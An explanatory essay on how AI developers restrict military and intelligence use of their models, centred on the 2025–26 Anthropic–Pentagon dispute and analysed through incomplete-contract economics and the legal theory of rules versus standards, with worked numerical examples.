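# Rules versus standards in AI deployment contracts with state security agencies

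## What AI developers promise security agencies

Companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, sell them to armed forces and intelligence services as well as to the public. They usually attach conditions, stating publicly and in their contracts that the agency will not use the model for certain purposes. These often include mass surveillance of the country's own people and weapons that pick a target and fire without a human decision.

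In the winter of 2025–26, these conditions led to a public dispute in the United States. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to give up two prohibitions, and the government tried to exclude it from federal business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on the treatment of Anthropic.

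### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is a direct contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history of the award and is the fullest public account of the relationship.

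Security agencies can also get a model as part of another company's product. The software company Palantir supplies the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System platform, which runs Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that in such cases the developer has a commercial agreement with the contractor, the contractor has an agreement with the government, and the restrictions may be scattered across both. The developer's own contract with the government, if it has one, may therefore not determine how soldiers use the model in the field. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, referred to the terms of the company's contract "with our Prime contractor", meaning the firm that holds the main contract with the government.

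Agencies can also use a model hosted on a cloud provider's servers. How much control the developer keeps then depends on which parts of the deployment it runs. With Claude, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, Judge Lin found, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement, in which OpenAI also delivers its models through the cloud but keeps its own monitoring and filters running around them.

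### Other transaction agreements and usage policies

Anthropic's award of July 2025 was an other transaction agreement, a type of defence contract outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. In an ordinary purchase, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, supplies standard clauses, and the Contract Disputes Act governs disputes. The contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. Neither the regulation nor the statute applies automatically to an other transaction agreement. The parties may copy the ordinary procedures into it, but Tillipman stresses that they don't have to, so termination rights, dispute procedures and remedies exist only as far as somebody negotiated them. A developer in a strong bargaining position could get better protection than the standard rules offer, but one that signs in a hurry may have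 almost none.

Developers usually put the restrictions in a usage policy, a list of what customers may not do with a model, and the contract makes that policy binding. Anthropic has one for commercial customers and a looser one for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed offensive cyber operations, some kinds of intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

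A usage policy of this sort is only a promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon version "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic cannot technically enforce it or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

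### Three forms of commitment

Developers have tried to limit security agencies in three ways.

A specific prohibition names a use and forbids it whether or not the law allows it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans is the clearest example. If government lawyers concluded that a mass surveillance programme was legal, the ban would still cover it.

An all-lawful-uses clause lets the agency use the system for anything the law permits. Under OpenAI's published terms, the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", and the passages that follow cite statutes, the Constitution and the Pentagon's own directives. The agency is promising to obey laws that already bind it, and whether putting that promise in a contract adds anything is disputed.

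A technical safeguard works through the system, so it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. OpenAI says that it will serve its models to the Pentagon only from the cloud and will not install them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. An officer who wanted to build the model into a weapon would therefore not have a copy to use. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, a set of technical safeguards that includes automatic classifiers, and assigns security-cleared staff to the work.

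Actual agreements mix these forms, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not cleanly compare one form with another. OpenAI's agreement defers to the law, relies heavily on technical safeguards and, since an amendment in March 2026, also names domestic surveillance as a forbidden use. Anthropic insisted on named prohibitions but also trains limits into its models. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave the example that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

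The companies disagree about which safeguards matter. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and criticised rivals that rely mainly on usage policies for protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information claimed to publish.

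The Pentagon objects mainly to named prohibitions. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*) that there was considerable grey area around what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official said the military could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or if Claude unexpectedly blocked some of them.

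Whether a commitment is a rule or a standard hardly matters as long as the agency only wants what the developer is happy to sell. The commitment is tested when the agency wants something the developer refuses. The questions then are whether it still restrains the agency and, if not, what overrides it. The American dispute is the best-documented case of this so far.

### The dispute, from Claude Gov to the appeals court

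US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The two prohibitions caused no visible trouble. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with usage restrictions in place, and the $200 million award came in July 2025. Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. As late as February 2026, according to Axios, the military was using OpenAI, Google and xAI models only in unclassified settings.

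In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two restrictions. From 4 December Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

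Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic had not agreed by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Hegseth said the government might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

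At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to move to another supplier.

OpenAI reached its agreement that same day and published excerpts on 28 February. In the public backlash that followed, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language on domestic surveillance. It also said the Pentagon had assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement.

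Talks with Anthropic had not quite ended either. On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, chiefly on the ground that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 supply chain law, and held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both rulings left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier,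 which it was already doing. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on that migration two weeks before the appeals ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, since the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November. By early December 2026, neither a decision on rehearing nor a settlement had become public.

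### What is public

Most of the contracts are not public. OpenAI has released a few paragraphs of its agreement and the March amendment, but not the whole text, and Tillipman notes that the company never said what kind of contract it is. This limits how far anyone can check OpenAI's claims about the agreement. The company says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Tillipman writes that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how this provision works or who would enforce it.

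Anthropic's side is better documented because of the lawsuits. The government had to file its record of the decision, which includes three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, and people on both sides gave sworn declarations. Much of Judge Lin's account of Claude Gov and its usage policy comes from those declarations, and neither side disputed it. That makes it more reliable than a company's blog post or an unnamed official's remarks to a reporter. The agreements between Anthropic and partners such as Palantir are still private.

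How the agencies use the models is even harder to establish. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and had hinted at disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. In the California case, Michael described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, which looks like the same exchange. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Both sides accept that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection. If an agency had broken one of the two prohibitions outright, Anthropic would have had no direct way of knowing.

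## Incomplete contracts: who decides about uses nobody listed

During a two-year contract for an AI model, the agency will probably think of uses that neither side had in mind when they signed, and someone will have to decide whether to allow them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly using coal mines, printing presses and prisons as examples. They start from the premise that no real contract covers everything.

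### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what happens in every situation that may arise. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes actual contracts as "poorly worded, ambiguous", with important things missing. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, gives the three usual explanations. The parties cannot foresee everything. Even if they could, writing it all down might cost too much. And a court can enforce a term only if it can understand the term and establish the relevant facts.

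All three apply to an AI model. The uses of a system that can translate, write code and summarise intercepted messages are harder to foresee than those of a radar set. Drafting costs may matter more than one would expect in a $200 million deal. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) summarises a model by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry in which even tiny drafting costs make a vague contract the best choice. The drafters have to distinguish each new category from all the others, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of categories, while each extra category settles only a small share of cases. In the same model, the cost of proving a breach does not make contracts vague, because the parties pay it only for what actually happens. If the model is right, a phrase like "mass surveillance" could stay vague even when both parties have excellent lawyers.

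Some gaps are deliberate. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, reports on work by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart about parties who leave out matters they can foresee. A developer and an agency might do this with a sensitive use because raising it could prevent a deal.

The third explanation, the limits of courts, depends on a distinction between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if both parties know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another outside judge. Suppose a developer and an agency both know that a series of database searches amounted to mass surveillance. The developer may still be unable to prove it, because the term has no agreed threshold or because the evidence is classified. The breach of a ban on mass surveillance is then observable but not verifiable, so the developer cannot count on a court to enforce the ban.

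Most of the economic models assume that both parties can at least see what is happening, but Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.

### Residual control

When a contract does not cover a situation, somebody still decides what happens. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run, which the contract does not mention, would be profitable. The owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call this power residual control and treat it as the essence of ownership.

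*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces ownership to a single power, the power to exclude others from the asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of a client list decides who may see it. People who need the asset tend to act in the owner's interest because they will have to bargain with the owner later.

This version suits AI models well because it focuses on who can cut off access. OpenAI keeps some of that power by running its own safeguards around a model in the cloud. Anthropic still legally owns Claude, but it cannot switch off a copy it has handed over for classified use, so it has given up most of what Hart and Moore mean by ownership.

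### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to use a model in a way the contract does not mention. The use is worth 100 to the agency. The developer would lose 30, perhaps through resignations and lost customers. Together they gain 70 if the use goes ahead.

If the agency has residual control, it proceeds without paying, gaining 100 while the developer loses 30. If the developer has residual control, the agency must buy permission. Any price between 30 and 100 leaves both better off. These models usually assume that the two split the gain equally, in which case the agency pays 65 and each side gains 35.

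Now suppose the use costs the developer 150. It would leave the two of them 50 worse off in total, so it should not happen. A developer with residual control refuses, since the agency would offer at most 100. An agency with residual control would like to proceed, but the developer can pay it not to. Any payment between 100 and 150 works, and if they split the gain equally, the developer pays 125.

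So the use goes ahead when the cost is 30 and not when it is 150, whoever has the right to decide. Residual control only determines who pays. Grossman and Hart get the same result in general if bargaining costs nothing and both sides have the same information. In their theory, the allocation of control still matters because it affects how much each side will invest beforehand when it fears that the other will later exploit its dependence (the hold-up problem).

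Security work often fails to meet those conditions. The agency may be unable to tell the developer about a secret operation, and a developer that has never heard of a use cannot offer money to prevent it. In an emergency there may be no time to talk. It is also hard to picture a software company paying the Pentagon 125 not to use its software. Without a bargain, whoever has residual control gets its way:

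| Situation | Agency decides | Developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 30, bargaining works | Use goes ahead, no payment (agency +100, developer −30) | Use goes ahead, agency pays 65 (agency +35, developer +35) |
| Cost 150, bargaining works | No use, developer pays 125 (agency +125, developer −125) | No use, no payment (0 and 0) |
| Cost 30, no bargaining | Use goes ahead (agency +100, developer −30) | No use (0 and 0), and a joint gain of 70 is lost |
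| Cost 150, no bargaining | Use goes ahead (agency +100, developer −150), a joint loss of 50 | No use (0 and 0) |

Each allocation now produces one mistake. Agency control allows a use that does 50 more harm than good, and developer control blocks one that would have done 70 more good than harm. Which is worse depends on how often each case comes up. If *p* is the probability that the harm is 30, agency control yields an average net benefit of 70*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and developer control yields zero. Agency control is better when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. An agency that expects most of its unlisted uses to do the supplier little harm has a reasonable argument for deciding alone, especially when time is short. The argument weakens if a few of those uses would be extremely harmful.

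### People who are not at the table

Suppose the unlisted use is a surveillance programme, and the harm to the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract, is 200. The programme's benefit is 100 and the harm to the developer is 30, so it now does 130 more harm than good (100 − 30 − 200 = −130).

If bargaining works, the programme still goes ahead. An agency with residual control proceeds as before, and a developer with residual control sells its permission for 65. Neither has to take account of the 200. When the developer's own cost is 150, the two sides do stop the programme, but they do so to spare the developer that cost, and the people under surveillance benefit only incidentally.

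A developer's veto protects outsiders only if the developer cares about them or cannot make a deal. If the developer feels a fraction *a* of the harm as its own cost, because its staff object or its reputation suffers, its total cost is 30 + 200*a*. This exceeds the agency's benefit of 100 once *a* is above 0.35. Below that level, the agency can pay the developer to agree. If secrecy rules out a bargain, a developer with a working veto blocks the programme however little it cares about outsiders, because nobody can pay it to agree. The obstacles to bargaining that made developer control look wasteful in the table therefore make it more protective of outsiders here.

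The agency might also care about the harm to citizens. If it counted more than half of the 200 against its own benefit, it would drop the programme without being asked. Much of the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic is about whether an agency would count that harm. People who trust elected governments and the law to do so will see little reason for a company to have a veto, while those who doubt it, particularly where the public cannot see what is happening, may want a second party who can refuse, even a commercial one. The theory of incomplete contracts cannot settle who is right.

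### Who has residual control under each kind of clause

In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (1989), Hart defines ownership of an asset as the right to use it in any way that no earlier contract, custom or law rules out. An all-lawful-uses clause gives the agency much the same right for as long as the contract runs, so the agency decides about any lawful use that nobody listed.

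Anthropic's ordinary terms leave far more of the decision to the developer. The *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), which cover customers who use Claude through Google's cloud, allow Anthropic to update the usage policy that binds those customers, so the company can prohibit an unwelcome new use after a customer has signed. In an earlier version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic also reserved the right to slow, suspend or end a violator's access.

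Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows exceptions for some government customers if the restrictions and safeguards are good enough "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early set of these exceptions, which let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to detect covert influence campaigns or human trafficking. All the other restrictions in the general policy stayed in force, so an agency that wanted to do something else on the prohibited list had to ask Anthropic for another exception.

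A short list of prohibitions leaves the developer with much less control over unlisted uses. Once Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in the talks of autumn 2025, the Pentagon would have decided on any use outside the two that remained. By then the two sides were quite close on unlisted uses. They were fighting over two specific rights and the unclear boundaries of those rights. If a contract bans mass surveillance without defining it, whoever interprets the term has residual control over every borderline programme.

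In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, Hart and Moore (2004) study contracts that rule out some outcomes and leave the rest for later negotiation, such as a concert contract that fixes the pianist's fee but not the programme. Leaving more open gives the parties flexibility but also more to haggle over, which can discourage investment. Hart and Moore conclude that parties should leave a matter open only as far as they are uncertain about it. If they know the answer should fall within some range, the contract should state that range. By that reasoning, a developer that is sure it will never accept a particular use should rule it out in the contract and leave the doubtful cases for later.

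The conclusion depends on whatever the parties have ruled out staying ruled out. The Pentagon accepted restrictions and later demanded that Anthropic drop them, which shows how easily that assumption can fail.

### Prisons, and a supplier that wants restraint

The closest economic work on government contracts is about prisons. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should hire a private company instead of using its own employees. They focus on quality that both sides can observe but cannot write into an enforceable contract.

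In their model, a contractor puts effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. The socially optimal effort is where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, meaning that the marginal saving, less the marginal damage to quality, equals the cost of a little more effort. A private contractor with residual control ignores the damage and continues until *c′(e) = 1*, so it cuts too much. A public employee needs the government's permission to make a cut, so must take the damage into account. But the employee keeps at most half of the gain from any new idea, and so has too little reason to look for savings or improvements.

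Hart and colleagues found that parts of real prison contracts were very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, which covered even the number of meals and the time between them. Its standard on the use of force was little more than an instruction to use it when justified and as a last resort. A Tennessee state report on three prisons recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months in the private one, against 21 and 51 in the two public ones. Differences in how the prisons reported injuries may explain part of that gap, and three prisons are a very small sample.

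The authors apply the same reasoning to other services. They favour private companies for making weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters greatly. They favour public control of the police, the armed forces and foreign policy. A government with a privatised foreign service would have to persuade and pay the contractor every time it changed policy. A private owner of nuclear weapons might withhold them in an emergency to demand an enormous payment.

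This is probably the best support for the Pentagon's position in this literature. The Pentagon buys an AI model much as it buys a weapon, but a supplier that can veto how the military uses the model starts to resemble a contractor running foreign policy. The official who complained to Axios about negotiating individual uses was describing the same problem.

The AI dispute reverses the roles in the prison analogy. The prison company exploits gaps in the contract to save money and the government wants it to behave better, whereas the AI supplier is asking for restraint and its customer might exploit the gaps. The quality that is hard to define is how carefully the agency uses the AI model, much as the proper use of force was hard to define in the prison contracts. With the roles reversed, the incomplete-contracts model suggests that an agency with residual control will go too far, because it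 keeps the benefit of an extra use and ignores some of the harm to others.

Hart and colleagues avoid that conclusion because their main model assumes that the official in charge perfectly represents everyone in society except the contractor. Under that assumption, the official in the surveillance example would already have subtracted the 200. They later relax the assumption to allow for corrupt officials and for politicians who favour interest groups, but they do not consider an agency that harms the public in secret. The original version of the model also still applies to developers. A company that promises to test and monitor its systems can economise on that work, and an agency may find it hard to prove that the company did so.

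### Could a cleverer contract close the gap?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that such gaps need not do harm. The theory already assumes that parties who cannot describe future uses can still estimate what they stand to gain or lose, since otherwise they could not decide how much to invest. They could therefore write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. They would still need a way to make each side report its gains and losses honestly.

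Hart's lecture uses a coal mine to explain one way of doing this. In the example above, suppose an unlisted use costs the developer 30, but the developer claims 90 to get more compensation. The agency can accept the claim or challenge it by naming 30 as the true cost. If the agency challenges, the developer pays a large fine to a third party and must then say whether it would allow the use for 60, halfway between the two figures. A developer whose real cost is 30 would accept, showing that its claim was false, and the third party would give the fine to the agency. A developer whose real cost is 90 would refuse, and the agency would have to pay a fine for its false challenge. Because both sides know this in advance, the developer tells the truth and the agency never challenges a truthful claim. A court could enforce the procedure without learning the real cost, and it would hardly matter who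 had residual control.

Maskin and Tirole's result holds only if the parties dislike risk or can commit not to renegotiate. Tirole shows why with the example of a company that commissions research and promises the inventor more than half of an invention's value. When the invention arrives, the company can reject it as if it were worthless. Both sides would then lose by walking away, so they renegotiate, and the company gets the invention for half its value.

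Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. According to Hart's lecture, the model assumes that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot bring in a third party, and can always renegotiate after any procedure in the contract has run its course. He admits that these assumptions are strong and that he is not very comfortable with them. But he knows of no case in which anyone has used a contract of the kind Maskin and Tirole describe, and he came to think that the real explanation is that people are not fully rational. Maskin and Tirole accept that drafting costs matter in practice, but they object that the standard models do not explain why.

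The objection has less force for security contracts than it does in theory. The challenge procedure only works if the agency knows roughly how much the developer loses from a use and the developer knows the use is happening. Hart notes later work showing that such schemes can fail when the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect, and in a classified programme they share far less. Even a perfect version would include only the gains and losses of the two signatories. It would allow the surveillance programme whenever the developer's loss was 30, even though the people under surveillance would still lose 200.

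## Rules, standards and references to outside law

When a contract contains a phrase like "mass surveillance", the parties often cannot tell which uses the contract covers, although the surveillance example assumed they could. Somebody has to decide how many people, what kinds of data and how much automation amount to mass surveillance. The parties can settle this while drafting, or leave it until the question comes up over an actual programme.

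### Four separate questions

A speed limit of 50 is a rule because the lawmaker chose the number in advance, while "drive reasonably" is a standard because a court decides what was reasonable after the accident. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two only by when the law's content is decided. People often confuse this distinction with three other matters.

Both rules and standards can be strict or lenient. A speed limit of 200 is a rule that restrains hardly anybody, while a duty to drive with the utmost care is a demanding standard. A developer that wants a strict limit therefore still has to choose between a rule and a standard.

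Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a legal command is from when its content is decided. A speed rule can be detailed, with different limits for rain, lorries and school hours, while a judge applying a standard such as "reasonably" may consider only the weather. Contract scholars tend to treat vague terms and standards as the same thing because vague words usually leave the content to be decided later, but such words can acquire a settled meaning. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, note that once courts have interpreted "best efforts", their decisions narrow what the phrase can mean in later contracts. Disputes over classified work rarely produce public rulings that could do this, so a vague term in a classified contract will probably stay vague.

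It also matters who interprets the contract, which could be a court, an arbitrator, the developer or the agency's own lawyers. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. If a legislature tells drivers to go at a "reasonable" speed instead of setting a limit of 50, it leaves the decision about how fast they may drive to whoever applies the law.

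### Over- and under-inclusion

Schauer's everyday example is a restaurant owner who puts up a sign reading "No dogs allowed" because dogs tend to annoy the customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid old dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a customer with a screeching parrot. A doorman who follows the rule turns the placid dog away. If he judges each animal by whether it would be a nuisance, he is applying the rule's purpose directly instead of following the rule. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, count this mismatch between a rule and its purpose as one of the disadvantages of governing by rules.

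A numerical limit on surveillance would have the same problem. If a contract forbade an agency to run a model over the records of more than 10,000 Americans, the agency could still use the model to follow 9,000 journalists, but not to find and warn a million people whose bank details a foreign service had stolen.

Kaplow cautions that such comparisons often set a simple rule against a sophisticated standard. If a rule included as many exceptions as a careful judge would think of, it would fit its purpose about as well as the standard does, but it would take much more work to write.

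### What rules and standards cost

In Kaplow's analysis, rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more each time someone applies them. The people who apply a rule or standard include those deciding how to act as well as judges reviewing the act later.

Suppose a rule costs 200 to draft and 1 per application, while a standard costs 20 to draft and 10 per application. For *n* applications, the rule costs 200 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 10*n*. Both cost 220 at 20 applications. The standard is cheaper for fewer applications (70 against 205 for five), and the rule is cheaper for more (300 against 1,020 for 100).

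An agency may consult the limits on an AI model thousands of times, which favours rules for its routine work. Standards are better suited to rare events. If there is a one in ten chance of a crisis that would call for 50 decisions, the expected number of times a rule would be applied is only five, too few to justify drafting it in advance, even though the parties would be glad of it if the crisis came. Standards also suit varied situations, because rules that cover them are harder to draft.

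Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a norm requires are more likely to comply with it. An analyst can check a numerical limit in a minute, but may guess at the meaning of "mass surveillance" rather than wait a week for a lawyer.

### When one party applies the standard to itself

The discussion so far has assumed that a neutral party applies the standard. Under a secret contract, the agency's own officers and lawyers will make most of the decisions, and often nobody outside the agency will review them.

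This makes the standard look cheaper. The agency does not have to persuade anyone, so each application might cost 2 instead of 10. The break-even point with the rule would then rise from 20 applications to 180.

If, in one application out of ten, the agency approves a programme that a neutral judge would have stopped, and each such programme does 130 more harm than good, as the surveillance programme did in the earlier example, these mistakes add an average loss of 13 per application. The total burden of the self-applied standard would then be 15 per application, and the rule would be less burdensome overall from 13 applications onwards.

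| Applications | Rule | Standard, neutral judge | Standard, agency decides, mistakes ignored | Standard, agency decides, mistakes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 70 | 30 | 95 |
| 20 | 220 | 220 | 60 | 320 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,020 | 220 | 1,520 |

Most of those losses fall on people outside the contract, so an agency that counts only its own costs will get figures close to the third column and prefer the standard. The comparison makes the rule look better than it is because it omits the harm from over- and under-inclusion. If that harm exceeds 14 per application, the standard costs less at any volume, even with a biased judge.

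The agency would also have to apply a rule to itself. A driver alone on the road can tell from the speedometer whether he is over a limit of 50, but nearly every driver sincerely believes that he drives reasonably. A rule makes it harder for an agency to deceive itself about its compliance, and it gives the agency's auditors something definite to check. It does little against an agency willing to break it and hide the violation.

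### Vague terms in commercial contracts

Companies often use vague terms, which is odd if those terms are so open to abuse. Scott and Triantis cite a database of 24,965 contracts, of which more than half contained a term with the word "reasonable" and 17 per cent contained a promise of "best efforts".

Scott and Triantis explain the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to spend money. A contract can call for a widget that weighs ten pounds or for one of merchantable quality. A court applying the first term only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe, while a court applying the second also has to decide whether weight matters. Scott and Triantis use the term "proxies" for measurable stand-ins such as weight. The parties can choose the proxies at the front end, during drafting, or leave the court to choose them at the back end, in litigation. In one American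 case, the Falstaff brewery had promised its best efforts to sell a brand of beer it had bought, and the judge measured those efforts against the sales of two similar brewers. The parties had avoided the expense of working out a measure during drafting, and would never have had to pay for one if they had stayed out of court.

Vague terms can also be harder to game. Baseball clubs are reluctant to pay a player for each home run, because he may then try for them when the team needs something else. A bonus for being named the league's most valuable player is vaguer and gives him a reason to play well in general. An agency could get around a limit of 10,000 records by splitting one large search into several small ones. A ban on "mass surveillance" would still cover those searches, provided someone independent applied it.

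Scott and Triantis assume that the court is unbiased, knows less than the parties do and has the benefit of hindsight. The court does not have to be very accurate to deter cheating. In their example, a seller can save 200 by putting a cheap veneer on a product, but owes 400 in damages if a court finds that he did. If the court catches a cheating seller 75 per cent of the time, he expects to pay 300, which leaves him 100 worse off. If it wrongly condemns an honest seller less than 25 per cent of the time, the honest seller expects to lose less than 100, so he does better by being honest. The term deters cheating in this example only if the two probabilities differ by more than 50 percentage points. A developer that cannot see how an agency uses its model has little evidence to give a court, so an agency that breaks its promise may be almost as likely to win a lawsuit as one that keeps it.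 The threat of damages would then have almost no effect on what the agency does.

Companies sometimes choose vague terms even when precise ones would be easy to write. Merger agreements usually let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the business it is buying. Lawyers have urged drafters to replace the phrase with a figure, such as a given fall in earnings, and after the 2008 financial crisis they predicted that drafters would do so. Choi and Triantis (2010) observe in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that this mostly did not happen. They argue that the cost of litigating a vague term is useful because it discourages bad claims.

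Suppose a seller stands to win 100 by forcing a reluctant buyer to complete the deal, suing costs the seller 40, and the court decides correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the business is sound, the seller expects to win 70 on average and sues. If the business has collapsed, the seller expects to win only 30 and does not sue. Only sellers with sound businesses go to court, even though the court is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If suing cost 20, both kinds of seller would sue, and if it cost 80, neither would.

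The mechanism works only if the court's judgments correlate somewhat with the truth, the seller has to pay before knowing the result, and the seller knows whether its claim is good. A developer that suspects an agency of mass surveillance generally does not know whether its claim is good. Since it would have the same information in good cases and bad ones, it would sue in both or in neither, and the cost of litigation would not separate them. Choi and Triantis aim only to show that vagueness can be useful in this way and do not compare it with other solutions.

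They also review less flattering explanations for vague language. It helps to close a deal because each side can read into it what it wants, and a party that insists on precision may look as though it expects a quarrel. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, first asks drafters whether a vague term would give their side a material strategic advantage, and recommends vagueness if it would. An agency that expects to interpret the contract itself would plainly gain such an advantage. Thomas then asks whether a precise term would reveal confidential information. An agency has a legitimate reason to worry about this, because the supplier would learn a good deal about its methods from a detailed list of permitted and forbidden surveillance.

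### Following the law

A promise to follow the law is hard to classify as either a rule or a standard. It is short and general, like a standard, but it takes its content from outside the contract, and that content includes both rules and standards. In an emergency, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general authorise surveillance before a court has approved it, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days, a deadline that is a rule. The Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches and seizures" is a standard, as is the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

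An all-lawful-uses clause can therefore set exact limits on one use and almost none on another. Adding citations may not make the contract more precise, since that depends on what the cited texts contain.

The outside rules a contract refers to can also change without either side amending the contract. Congress can amend a statute, the courts can reinterpret the Constitution, the president can replace an executive order, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives. If a contract only requires the Pentagon to follow its directives, it can change part of its own promise by revising them, much as Anthropic can change its commercial customers' obligations by updating its usage policy.

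### Static and moving references

A static reference points to a law as it stood on a particular date, and a moving reference points to the law as it stands when somebody acts. Suppose a contract signed in 2026 requires an agency to follow a certain directive, and the agency loosens the directive in 2027. If the reference is moving, the agency then has to follow only the looser text under the contract, but if it is static, the agency still has to follow the 2026 text. OpenAI's phrase "as they exist today" reads like a static reference, though whether a contract can hold a government agency to an earlier version of the law is a separate legal question.

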